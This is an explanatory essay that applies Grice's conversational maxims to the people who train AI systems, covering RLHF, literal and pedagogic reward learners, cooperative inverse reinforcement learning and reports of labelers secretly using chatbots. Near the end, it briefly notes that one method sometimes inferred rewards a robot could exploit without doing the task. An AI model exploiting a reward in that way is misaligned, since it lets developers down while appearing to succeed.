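# Grice's four ways of failing a conversational maxim, applied to the people who teach AI systems

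## What are Grice's four ways of failing a maxim?

Paul Grice (1913–1988) was a British philosopher of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, he was the first to systematically study how a speaker's meaning can differ from the meaning of the sentence spoken. He treated conversation as a cooperative activity with a small set of rules, which he called maxims. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) lists four ways a speaker can fail a maxim: breaking it quietly, opting out of it, facing two maxims that conflict, and breaking it so openly that the hearer looks for a further meaning.

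People who train AI systems do something close to speaking. A labeler rates, compares or annotates material, for instance by marking the better of two chatbot answers. A demonstrator performs a task, such as washing dishes on camera, so that a machine can learn from it. A system that learns from these people must assume something about why they acted as they did. If it treats every rating and demonstration as a sincere attempt to help, it will sometimes draw a wrong conclusion, and the error will depend on how the teacher failed. Grice wrote about conversation, not machine learning, so applying his list to labelers and demonstrators is an interpretation.

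### The Cooperative Principle and the maxims

Grice begins with one person asking another how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. The other replies that he thinks the friend is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker says only that the friend has not been to prison, but he conveys something else, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might give in to temptation. Grice called this an implicature, meaning what a speaker conveys without saying it.

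To explain how hearers get from the words to the implicature, Grice supposed that talk is normally a joint effort with a purpose both sides accept. Under his Cooperative Principle, speakers should contribute what that purpose requires at each stage of the exchange. He placed four groups of maxims under this principle.

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
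- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

Grice treated this list as tentative. He left out social rules such as "Be polite", though he thought they could produce implicatures too. He doubted whether the rule against saying too much belonged there, since a talkative speaker perhaps only wastes time. One reason to keep it is that a hearer may assume the extra information has a point and look for it. He also considered some maxims more important than others, since people forgive a long-winded speaker more readily than one who says what he believes to be false.

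Grice called his own wording of the maxims too narrow, because it treated talk as only an efficient exchange of information, when people also talk to influence or direct what others do. This matters a good deal for teachers of AI systems, because a labeler who gives a rating both reports an opinion and changes how a model will behave.

Hearers work out an implicature by asking what the speaker must be thinking if he is still cooperating. In Grice's example, a stranded driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The reply is relevant only if the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, so that is what he implicates. Grice set three conditions for such an inference: the hearer presumes that the speaker is observing the maxims, or at least the Cooperative Principle; that presumption holds only if the speaker thinks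 what he implicates; and the speaker expects the hearer to be able to see this.

### Cooperation without talk

Grice wanted to present talking as a special case of purposive, rational behaviour, and he gave each group of maxims a counterpart outside conversation. A mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six (Quantity). A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt, and one who needs a spoon does not expect a trick rubber spoon (Quality). A cook who is mixing ingredients does not expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth may be useful later (Relation). A helper should also make clear what he is contributing and do it at a reasonable pace (Manner).

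These examples are why the maxims can apply to training data. A labeler who clicks on the left-hand answer says nothing, and neither does a demonstrator who folds a towel on film, but each gives a partner something the partner needs for a joint task. The maxims apply more easily to ratings, because a rating answers a question (which of these is better?) and can match or misreport what the labeler thinks. A demonstration asserts nothing, but it can still be genuine or spurious, or too much or too little, as the sugar and the screws can. Grice reserved "implicature" for what people convey by saying something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so talking about what a demonstration implicates stretches the term.

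Cooperation in this sense does not require goodwill. Grice noted that two people mending a car share an immediate aim, but their ultimate aims may conflict, since each may want to drive off and leave the other stranded. A labeler who cares only about the pay can therefore cooperate fully, as long as he does the task. Critics of the theory doubt that real conversations involve even this much common purpose.

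### The four failures

Grice wrote that a speaker may "quietly and unostentatiously" violate a maxim. He gave no example, and added only that such a speaker will in some cases be liable to mislead. *Grice's Cooperative Principle*, a page of course material from Lancaster University, equates a covert breach of Quality with a lie and a covert breach of Quantity with being "economical with the truth". For example, a man selling a car might truthfully describe its new tyres and leave out the failing gearbox, which misleads the buyer without a lie. Someone who states as fact a thing that he believes but never checked isn't lying either, but he has broken the rule about evidence. A violation is quiet when the speaker does not let the hearer see it. It is less clear whether he must also intend to hide it. The Lancaster page describes the breach as surreptitious, which suggests intent, while Grice's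 wording would also cover a careless speaker.

A speaker opts out of a maxim by saying, or letting it become plain, that he will not cooperate as the maxim requires. Grice's example is "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed." The hearer doesn't get the information, but he knows that he is missing it. The University of Edinburgh's *Grice's maxims*, another page of course material, lists stock phrases for opting out, including "No comment" for Quantity and "I have no evidence for this, but..." for Quality. The phrase about evidence doesn't quite fit Grice's definition, in which the speaker leaves the Cooperative Principle as well as the maxim, because someone who passes on a rumour and calls it a rumour is arguably still cooperating.

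In a clash, the speaker cannot satisfy one maxim without breaking another. Grice imagines two people planning a holiday in France. One would like to visit a friend, if the detour is not too long, and asks where the friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." He knows this is too vague to plan a route with, but he lacks adequate evidence to name a town. He breaks the maxim of Quantity to keep the maxim of Quality, and the hearer correctly infers that he does not know the town.

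A speaker flouts a maxim when he fails it blatantly. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy, and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he has come to tutorials regularly. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. In an example for Quality, a man says "He's a fine friend" about someone who has betrayed his secret to a business rival. His listeners know the story, so they understand that he means the opposite. In an example for Relation, a guest at a genteel tea party calls Mrs X an old bag. After an appalled silence, another guest remarks on the delightful summer weather, which conveys that nobody should discuss the insult.

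When a speaker fails a maxim, it matters a great deal to anyone learning from them whether they are still cooperating. In a clash or a flout, they are. The travelling companion and the letter-writer each break a maxim while still trying to serve the exchange, so the hearer can learn something true from what they said. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the same reading of Grice, that a speaker who breaks a maxim may still be cooperating, either to avoid breaking another maxim or to convey something unsaid.

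Opting out suspends cooperation by definition. Quiet violation also suspends it, though this is an interpretation of Grice, who wrote that the quiet violator may mislead but did not say outright that such a speaker has abandoned the Cooperative Principle. The hearer doesn't notice the violation, so he still assumes the speaker is cooperating and draws the usual inference from that false assumption.

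### How a hearer recognises a flout

Hearers recognise a flout by ruling out the other three ways of failing a maxim. Suppose a speaker has plainly failed one. If he could not have satisfied it without breaking another, he faces a clash. If he has made his unwillingness to follow it plain, he is opting out. Quiet violation is unlikely, because a speaker who wanted to mislead would hardly have failed the maxim openly. If none of these explains the failure, the hearer works out the implicature by asking how a cooperative person could have said what the speaker said.

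Grice interprets the reference letter by elimination. The teacher is not opting out, because he could have declined to write at all. He does not lack evidence, because the candidate is his own pupil. He also knows that the reader wants more information, and a letter this thin could not pass for a full one. He must therefore want to convey something he is reluctant to write down, and a low opinion of the pupil's philosophy would explain his reluctance.

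The letter and the answer about the South of France both break the maxim of giving enough information, and the amount of information doesn't distinguish the clash from the flout. If the letter-writer had taught the candidate only English composition, the same two compliments would be all he could vouch for. The letter would then be a clash instead of a flout, and a reader who inferred contempt would be unfair to the candidate.

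According to Grice, a hearer reasoning this way relies on the conventional meaning of the words, the Cooperative Principle and its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both parties share all of this and know or assume that they do. The letter's reader relies almost entirely on context and background knowledge to choose among the possible explanations. Even then, Grice conceded, several explanations might each restore the presumption of cooperation, in which case the speaker has conveyed only that one or another of them is true.

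### The people who teach AI systems

Much of the labelers' work is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers in line with those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. The difference between two answers' scores usually determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer one to the other (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, 2025).

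Labelers can say little about the answers they compare. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. In early work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, researchers collected judgements on an eight-point scale, then reduced each one to A or B before training the reward model. The winning answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, so it may still be wrong.

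Developers often buy this work from outside firms and agree with them on detailed instructions. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a published account of the model's training and testing, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as tasks for such workers, in a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces. AI models now do part of the teaching. Lambert thinks machine-written example answers have largely replaced human-written ones, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

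Robot makers need video of people doing things. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) describes Micro1, a Californian firm with about 4,000 contractors in 71 countries. Each contractor receives headgear for a camera, filming instructions and a list of tasks such as cooking, cleaning and pet care, and must submit at least ten hours of video a week. The founder of another supplier, Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India to film* (Hadid, 2026) reports that people across India also earn money by recording household chores. Grice's account allows for motives as modest as that of Salvador Arciga, who tells the Los Angeles Times in *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) that he accepts $80 for two hours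 of footage because he has to do his chores anyway.

### The maxims restated for a teacher

Researchers have applied Grice's maxims to teaching before. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) describes work by Shafto and colleagues that compared learning by experiment, learning by imitating demonstrations, and learning from acts that a teacher meant as communication. A learner that assumed its teacher was following something like the maxims could generalise correctly from fewer examples.

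*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) built two of the maxims into a learner that received comments from human teachers. Based on Quantity, the learner treated a bare phrase such as "pink circles" as praise, since teachers often left "are good" unsaid. It also lowered the value it assigned to every feature the teacher had not mentioned, based on Relation. But if a hurried teacher forgets to mention a feature that matters, the learner will count the omission as evidence that the feature is useless.

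Neither work restates the maxims as instructions to the teacher. One way of doing so is this:

| Maxim | For a labeler | For a demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much detail as the task calls for, and no more | Show the whole task, without steps that it does not need |
| Quality | Give the rating you believe, on evidence you have | Do the task in earnest, in a way you have reason to think right |
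| Relation | Judge the thing the instructions ask about | Perform the assigned task, not some other one |
| Manner | Make your choice and your comments easy to read | Keep your hands in view, work in order, and do not dawdle |

Quality is the easiest maxim to apply to labelers, and both of its parts are relevant. It forbids saying what you believe is false and saying what you lack adequate evidence for. Suppose a labeler has to compare two long answers about mixing medicines. She reads the opening lines of each and thinks the second is better. She hasn't lied, because she believes her rating, but she lacks adequate evidence for it, and her click doesn't show that.

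The accepted purpose determines what the labeler's belief should be about, and the developer's instructions usually try to fix that purpose. If the developer tells labelers to reward thoroughness, a labeler who privately likes short answers cooperates by choosing the thorough one. Lambert considers it an open question whether professional workers follow such instructions or their own values.

Quantity and Manner fit ratings less well. A labeler with two buttons cannot say why she prefers an answer, or by how much, so the form may exclude information that the purpose requires. A single click also leaves little room for long-windedness. Demonstrators can fail both maxims in far more ways, such as skipping a step, blocking the lens with an elbow or leaving to answer the phone. Micro1 gives its contractors a rule of thumb that seems close to the maxim of Relation. Yang reports that the company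 tells them that anything they would want a robot to do for them is worth recording.

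## What does a learner assume when it reads every act as cooperative?

A learner that reads every act as cooperative may assume only that the teacher is sincere, so that a demonstrator does the task the way he wants it done and a labeler clicks on the answer she prefers. It may also assume that the teacher chose the act in order to inform it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first kind of learner literal and the second pedagogic.

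The two learners differ in what they infer from the things a teacher could have done but didn't. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who says she ate some of the cookies. Her sentence would still be true if she had eaten them all, so a literal listener leaves that possibility open. Most people conclude that there are cookies left, because a helpful speaker who had eaten them all would have said "all". In Grice's terms, the literal learner relies on something like the maxim of Quality, and the pedagogic learner relies on Quantity as well, though this mapping is an interpretation.

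### The walk past the grass

Milli and Dragan imagine a robot that watches a person walk somewhere and has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed too.

A literal teacher only wants to arrive. If the grass is permitted, she has no reason to favour either route, so she crosses it half the time and takes the pavement the other half. If it is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. Suppose she takes the pavement. The chance that the grass is permitted and she takes the pavement is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The chance that it is forbidden and she takes the pavement is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The literal learner therefore puts the probability that the grass is permitted at 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

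Unlike the other learner, the pedagogic learner assumes that the person would have crossed the grass if she were allowed to, to show that it was permitted. She took the pavement, so it assigns a probability of 0 to crossing being permitted. If she had crossed the grass, both learners would have concluded that it was permitted.

Each learner goes wrong when it meets the teacher it doesn't expect. A pedagogic learner that watches a literal teacher reads a lesson into a route she picked for no reason, and half of her walks past permitted grass leave it certain that the grass is forbidden. It can't easily correct this mistake. If the teacher crosses the grass the next day, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because the learner believes that she would never cross forbidden grass and would have crossed permitted grass the first time.

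A literal learner that watches a pedagogic teacher makes a milder mistake. Her walk on the pavement was a clear signal that the grass is forbidden, but the learner is only 2/3 sure of it. After three walks on the pavement, the learner's probability that the grass is permitted falls to 1/9.

### The reasoning as equations

The same reasoning works for any set of demonstrations and goals. Here *d* is a demonstration and *r* is a reward function, which scores each outcome by how well it matches what the teacher wants. Milli and Dragan define two teachers and two learners in sequence, each based on the one before. The equations assume that the learner initially treats all possible reward functions as equally likely, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

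- Literal teacher: $p_0^H(d \mid r) \propto \exp(r(d))$. She is more likely to give a demonstration the higher it scores, with occasional lapses.
- Literal learner: $p_0^R(r \mid d) \propto p_0^H(d \mid r)$. It favours the reward functions under which a literal teacher would probably have done what it saw.
- Pedagogic teacher: $p_1^H(d \mid r) \propto p_0^R(r \mid d)$. She favours the demonstrations that would lead a literal learner to the right reward function.
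- Pedagogic learner: $p_1^R(r \mid d) \propto p_1^H(d \mid r)$. It reasons as the literal learner does, but about a pedagogic teacher.

The recursion can continue, since a teacher could plan for a pedagogic learner, and so on. In the grass example, the third equation describes an only mildly pedagogic teacher. When the grass is permitted, a literal learner would give "permitted" a probability of 1 after seeing her cross it and 1/3 after seeing her take the pavement, so she crosses it three times in four. A learner that expects this teacher gives "permitted" a probability of 1/5 after seeing her take the pavement. Another round of the recursion lowers this to 1/7, the next lowers it to 1/9, and the values approach 0.

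The answer in the example is exactly 0 because the teacher always picks the clearest demonstration. Milli and Dragan use such a teacher as an illustration, but say it is unrealistic to expect people to choose so perfectly.

### Ratings and the Bradley-Terry formula

A labeler's click fits the literal teacher's equation, with two answers on the screen in place of a range of demonstrations. With only two options, the equation becomes the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for turning preferences into rewards:

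$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose 80% of labelers prefer answer A. The formula requires $e^{r(A)}$ to be four times $e^{r(B)}$, so the gap between the two rewards is ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split would give a gap of 0, and a 90% majority would give ln 9, or about 2.20. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the predicted preference.

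The reward model thus treats every click as a noisy report of how good the two answers are. It counts the fifth of labelers who chose B as evidence that B is not far behind A. If some of them chose B because they were tired or had misread the question, the formula still gives a reward gap of 1.39. It also has no term for a labeler who chooses an answer for what it will teach the model, so a reward model fitted this way is a literal learner.

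### A game with a single payoff

Some of the theory guarantees a cooperative teacher by giving teacher and learner the same payoff, as in the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They were responding to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act, assumes the actions are close to the best available, and works out which reward function would make them so. They objected that efficient behaviour can be a poor lesson. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate.

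Their game has two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the human learns a parameter θ that fixes the reward function. The robot doesn't see θ, though both players know how likely each value is. At every step, both see the state of the world, *s*, and choose their actions, $a^H$ and $a^R$. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The robot earns more for both of them once it knows θ, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

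Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the best teacher isn't always the best performer, using an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either fifty of each or ninety of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make ninety of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes fifty of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

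In the best joint solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while an expert acting alone does so only when θ is exactly 1/2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tell designers to expect experienced users to depart from expert performance to teach.

They also found that, in simulated navigation tasks, the robot did best when it expected its teacher to be fairly good but not perfect. A robot that expects her to act at random learns nothing from her actions. If it expects her to act perfectly, many different reward functions lead to the same path, so she can't signal which one is hers.

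The teacher in this game cannot have aims of her own. She may give up reward now to earn more later, and she may make mistakes, but whatever benefits her benefits the learner equally. Grice required much less, since the two people mending a car in his example need to share only their immediate aim. A labeler who clicks at random to finish sooner gains free time, but the learner's payoff doesn't include that gain. A learner built on this game could only treat her clicks as noise or, worse, as evidence of what she wants.

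Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with the principal–agent models of economics, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has his own desires. They argue that an artificial agent has no such desires, so misalignment arises only because it doesn't know what the human wants. That argument is about the learner, but a teacher who works for pay is an employee with her own desires, and the economists' model describes her better than the game does.

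Recent work still relies on these assumptions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the game to repeated encounters but keeps the shared objective. According to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), reward learning typically assumes a teacher who acts optimally apart from some noise, even though human input routinely falls short of that. Some newer methods try to estimate how reliable a teacher is.

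### How much a pedagogic teacher and learner gain

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) found a solution to the game by having each player take the other's reasoning into account. The human chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and the robot interprets them with that in mind. Milli and Dragan use "pedagogic" for the robot that Fisac and colleagues call "pragmatic".

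They tested it on a simulated kitchen, where the robot had to help prepare a meal without knowing which recipe the human had in mind. With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one 97% of the time. The rate was 46% when the human acted as an expert who ignored the robot's inferences and the robot interpreted her that way.

The pragmatic robot's advantage depends heavily on how precisely the human acts. In the simulation, the chance that she picks an action is proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality coefficient, so a low coefficient makes her erratic. The success rates of 97% and 46% were measured at a coefficient of 5. At a coefficient of 1, they fell to 29% and 24%. A perfectly rational human succeeded every time with the pragmatic robot and 71% of the time with the other one.

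In all of these runs, the simulated human matched the robot's model of her. The simulation shows what teacher and learner gain when that model is right, but it doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

Even two willing partners can misunderstand each other, because the game may have several solutions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The natural reading is that the blue button asks for the blue object, but the opposite convention works equally well if both sides expect it. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the more obvious convention.

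### Which wrong assumption costs more

Milli and Dragan ask what happens when a learner misjudges its teacher. Call the literal teacher and learner $H_0$ and $R_0$, call the pedagogic ones $H_1$ and $R_1$, and let *U* be the payoff that a pair shares. They prove that in any game with a common payoff,

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1).$$

The proof takes the inequalities one at a time, starting from the right. The pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to the pedagogic teacher, so replacing it with the literal learner cannot help. The pedagogic teacher is by definition at least as good for the literal learner as the literal teacher is. The literal learner is the best response to the literal teacher, so a pedagogic learner can do no better with her. A literal learner with a pedagogic teacher therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with a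 literal teacher.

The grass example gives the same order. Suppose that teacher and learner both lose by the square of the learner's error, meaning the gap between 1 and the probability it gives to the truth. The average losses, taking permitted and forbidden grass as equally likely, are these:

| Teacher | Learner | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1/18 |
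| Literal | Literal | 1/6 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1/4 |

The ranking gives a developer limited guidance, because a developer chooses the learner but usually can't choose the teachers. The pedagogic learner's loss is 1/18 lower than the literal learner's when the teacher is pedagogic, but 1/12 higher when the teacher is literal. The better choice therefore depends on how common each sort of teacher is. With these losses, the pedagogic learner is better overall once more than 60% of teachers are pedagogic. The theorem doesn't supply that threshold, which changes with the task and with the loss assigned to each error.

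The proof also requires the teacher and learner to have a common payoff. It therefore excludes a teacher who gains when the learner goes wrong, though it covers other teachers whether or not they think about the learner.

### What happened with human teachers

Milli and Dragan then turned to demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from real people in 2016. Sixty participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, moved through grid worlds made of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. The other tiles came in three colours, each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points). This gave eight possible reward functions, and the learner had to infer the true one from a demonstration.

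Participants earned two cents for every point. In the literal condition, only their own moves counted. In the pedagogic condition, the instructions also said that another person would watch the demonstration and then play in a different grid, and that this learner's points would be added to the participant's bonus. Participants in the pedagogic condition therefore stood to earn more if the learner did well, much as the theory assumes.

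The models followed the same pattern as the four equations above but were more elaborate. The literal model assigned higher probability to moves that led to more points. The pedagogic model also rewarded the teacher for every increase in a literal learner's belief in the true reward function. Milli and Dragan took the settings from later work by Ho and colleagues, who had found that these settings gave the best qualitative match to the same sort of demonstrations. Each learner started with equal belief in all eight reward functions and finally guessed the one it thought most likely.

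As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner with people in the literal condition did significantly worse than the literal learner with people in the pedagogic condition. But with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic learner was slightly less accurate than the literal one, although the theorem predicts the opposite. This difference wasn't statistically significant. Milli and Dragan concluded that the robot should be literal whether or not people are trying to teach.

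When simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly replaced the human teachers, the pedagogic learner won, as expected. The problem therefore came from how the human teachers differed from the model.

One explanation is that some people in the pedagogic condition weren't really teaching. Milli and Dragan checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model better described each participant. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the pedagogic condition. The other 30% had a financial reason to teach but behaved more like people who were just playing the game.

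They then simulated two kinds of mixture. In the first, each teacher had a 70% chance of following the pedagogic model and otherwise followed the literal one. The pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. In the second, every teacher switched between the models from one move to the next. An even blend fitted the real participants' moves best, and a 99-to-1 blend in either direction fitted far better than either pure model. The pedagogic learner was 97% accurate when all the simulated teachers used the even blend. Its accuracy fell to 90% when each teacher used a blend estimated from a real participant, which suggests that differences between people account for some of the lost accuracy.

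Milli and Dragan point out that the mixtures cannot fully explain the result. In the simulations, the pedagogic learner still beat the literal one even after losing ten points, but with real people it didn't. The participants must have departed from the model in some other way that hurt the pedagogic learner more, and the study doesn't identify it. The study was also one small experiment on one artificial task, so it is better evidence that the pedagogic assumption is fragile than that it is always the worse choice.

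### Why a better model of people may not help

The pedagogic learner did not become more accurate when Milli and Dragan tried to remedy the problem by giving it a more accurate model of its teachers. They had it assume the blend that had fitted people's moves much better.

They then proved, with a small example, that one model can be better than another at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what those people want. The example has two possible goals, three possible acts and nine observations. The two models agree about people who have goal 1 and disagree about people who have goal 2.

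| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal 2, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal 2, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Times observed with goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times observed with goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The first model predicts the acts better. It gives the nine observations four times the probability that the second model gives them. For inferring goals, though, acts 1 and 3 make no difference, because under either model only one goal could have produced them. Everything depends on the three appearances of act 2. The first model finds act 2 equally likely under both goals, so it gives the true goals a joint probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The second model leans towards goal 2, which was right two times out of three, and scores 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, which is slightly higher. (The published proof prints one exponent too high in this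 last product, but the listed data give 4/27 and the claim holds.)

The example also relies on a second error. Both models treat the two goals as equally common, but goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations. The second model's mistake about behaviour happens to offset this mistake about goals. If both models correctly treated goal 2 as twice as common, the first would score 4/27 and the second only 16/125, so the model that predicts behaviour better would also infer goals better. The proof therefore shows that correcting one error can do harm while another remains, not that accuracy itself is harmful. A learner with a model of human teachers will usually have several errors left.

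### Later tests and replies

Some later work supports the pedagogic learner. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied what happens if teacher and learner repeat the recursion until neither changes its behaviour. It proved that if their background beliefs differ slightly, their plans differ only slightly. In simulations, versions that stopped after one step lost more accuracy as the differences in belief grew. Teacher and learner tolerated smaller differences when they favoured the single most informative option too strongly. But the theorem assumes that both partners reason cooperatively, so it doesn't cover a literal teacher, who doesn't reason about the learner at all.

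Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to Milli and Dragan more directly. They point out that a literal learner has a limit on how much it can learn from one act. Suppose the act is one of *k* equally good choices under the true goal and one of *m* under a rival goal. If the learner's prior beliefs in the two goals are *b* and *b′*, its belief in the true goal cannot rise above

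$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,b'}$$

however rational it takes the teacher to be. On forbidden grass the pavement is the only good choice, while permitted grass leaves two. With even priors the limit is 2/3, which is the literal learner's answer in the grass example.

Lazarski and Fisac show the consequence in a block-building task. Two blocks are already stacked, the human adds one, and the robot adds the last. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape, and the robot initially gives it a probability of 1/4. She puts a block at the side. The literal robot raises that probability to 0.4, still considers the other shape more likely, and puts its own block on top. Putting her block on top would have made the first shape impossible, so with this robot neither move gets her what she wants. The pedagogic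 robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to signal it, so it takes the side block as a request for the first shape and completes it.

Lazarski and Fisac argue that the pedagogic robot's responsiveness is valuable even if its model of people is inaccurate, because it gives the human more control over the result. Their evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, with no human participants. In the same task, the pedagogic robot does worse with literal humans, who place the block at the side or on top at random when they want the second shape. If one person in four wants the first shape, the literal robot finishes the right shape 3/4 of the time and the pedagogic robot only 5/8 of the time. The literal robot is therefore better here by average success, which is the basis of Milli and Dragan's ranking. Lazarski and Fisac care more that a person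 who knows how to signal can always correct the robot. A developer's choice between the two robots depends on whether the people concerned will learn to signal.

A learner may not need either assumption. Milli and Dragan suggested fitting a model directly to infer goals, though they warned that this is harder to compute. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) similarly trains its learner on data that include known rewards, so the learner doesn't have to assume that the teacher performs the task well. On pick-and-place robot tasks, the method inferred the goal from gestures that only reached towards it. It scored 0.82 on a measure of closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward and zero or less for methods that imitate the demonstration. It failed mostly where the training data had gaps, sometimes inferring rewards that a robot could exploit without doing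 the task.

The strongest human evidence against Milli and Dragan's preference for the literal learner concerns language. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) simulates a speaker advising a listener on which mushrooms to pick. When the speaker was thinking only of the patch in front of them, a listener that expected general advice read too much into her words and did worse than a literal one. The listener avoided this error when it also estimated how far ahead the speaker was looking, but its conclusions were then more cautious.

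Sumers and colleagues then tested this on people in *How to talk so AI will learn*. The 99 participants each advised 28 tourists, choosing from menus either an instruction to pick a certain mushroom or a description of what a feature is worth. Learners that treated the advice as deliberately helpful earned more in later patches than the literal learner. The best of them, which estimated how far ahead each speaker was looking, averaged 0.94 points against the literal learner's 0.79. It also did slightly better than a learner that was given the number of patches the tourist would visit, which suggests that people didn't follow the theory exactly even when the experimenters controlled the situation.

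The result contradicts the grid-world study less sharply than it might seem to. Sumers and colleagues told every participant to choose the most helpful advice, so their sample had no counterpart to the literal condition. They also set the learners' estimate of how carefully people choose to whichever value worked best on the same data. They dropped 20 of the 119 people they recruited for failing comprehension or attention checks, which removed the teachers most likely to break a maxim through carelessness.

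## Do human teachers quietly break the maxims?

Some of them do. Several people paid to train chatbots have told reporters that they secretly let another chatbot do the work to save effort, and one has admitted to choosing bad answers on purpose to change the model. A labeler might also misreport her preferences to pull a shared model towards her own taste, a possibility that researchers have analysed mathematically. Neither the reporters nor the researchers use Grice's list, but all of these acts can be read as quiet violations, because the developer receives a faulty rating that looks normal.

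### Contractors who use chatbots

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, draws on interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that employers had dismissed people for using AI, and one said that colleagues used it "all the time". Another had used AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a firm that supplies such contractors. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

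Cox also obtained instructions for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They may not use automatic AI detectors either, because the instructions describe these as unreliable. They look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, too many em dashes and very fast completion, and judge the overall pattern instead of any one clue. They must not tell a contractor why they suspect her, since she could then hide her AI use more easily.

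Some contractors hide their use of AI from their employers. HuffPost Greece recounts interviews that New Scientist published in June 2026 with three people who train AI systems, under the names Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice said she feels no guilt about using ChatGPT for training tasks. She tells it to avoid the usual signs of machine writing, and she thinks employers catch only the most careless workers. Bob used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job that included catching others. His employer took random screenshots of workers' computers, and in them he would find ChatGPT open in another tab or a folder whose name revealed its use. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

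Alice quietly breaks the maxim of Quality on any reading of Grice, because she presents a chatbot's answer as her own and takes steps to hide this from her employer. A labeler who clicks at random without reading also breaks the maxim quietly, even if her click happens to match the choice she would have made after reading. If she skips the reading only because the time limit makes it impossible, her failure is closer to a clash.

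Carol's case is less clear. She first asked AI to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. At that stage she may still have been giving answers she believed and had reason to believe, though she was probably breaking her employer's rules. Later she found it easier to put everything through a chatbot. She now creates scenarios with help from one model and the accompanying files with help from another. She is the closest of the three to a demonstrator because she produces examples of work instead of judging someone else's.

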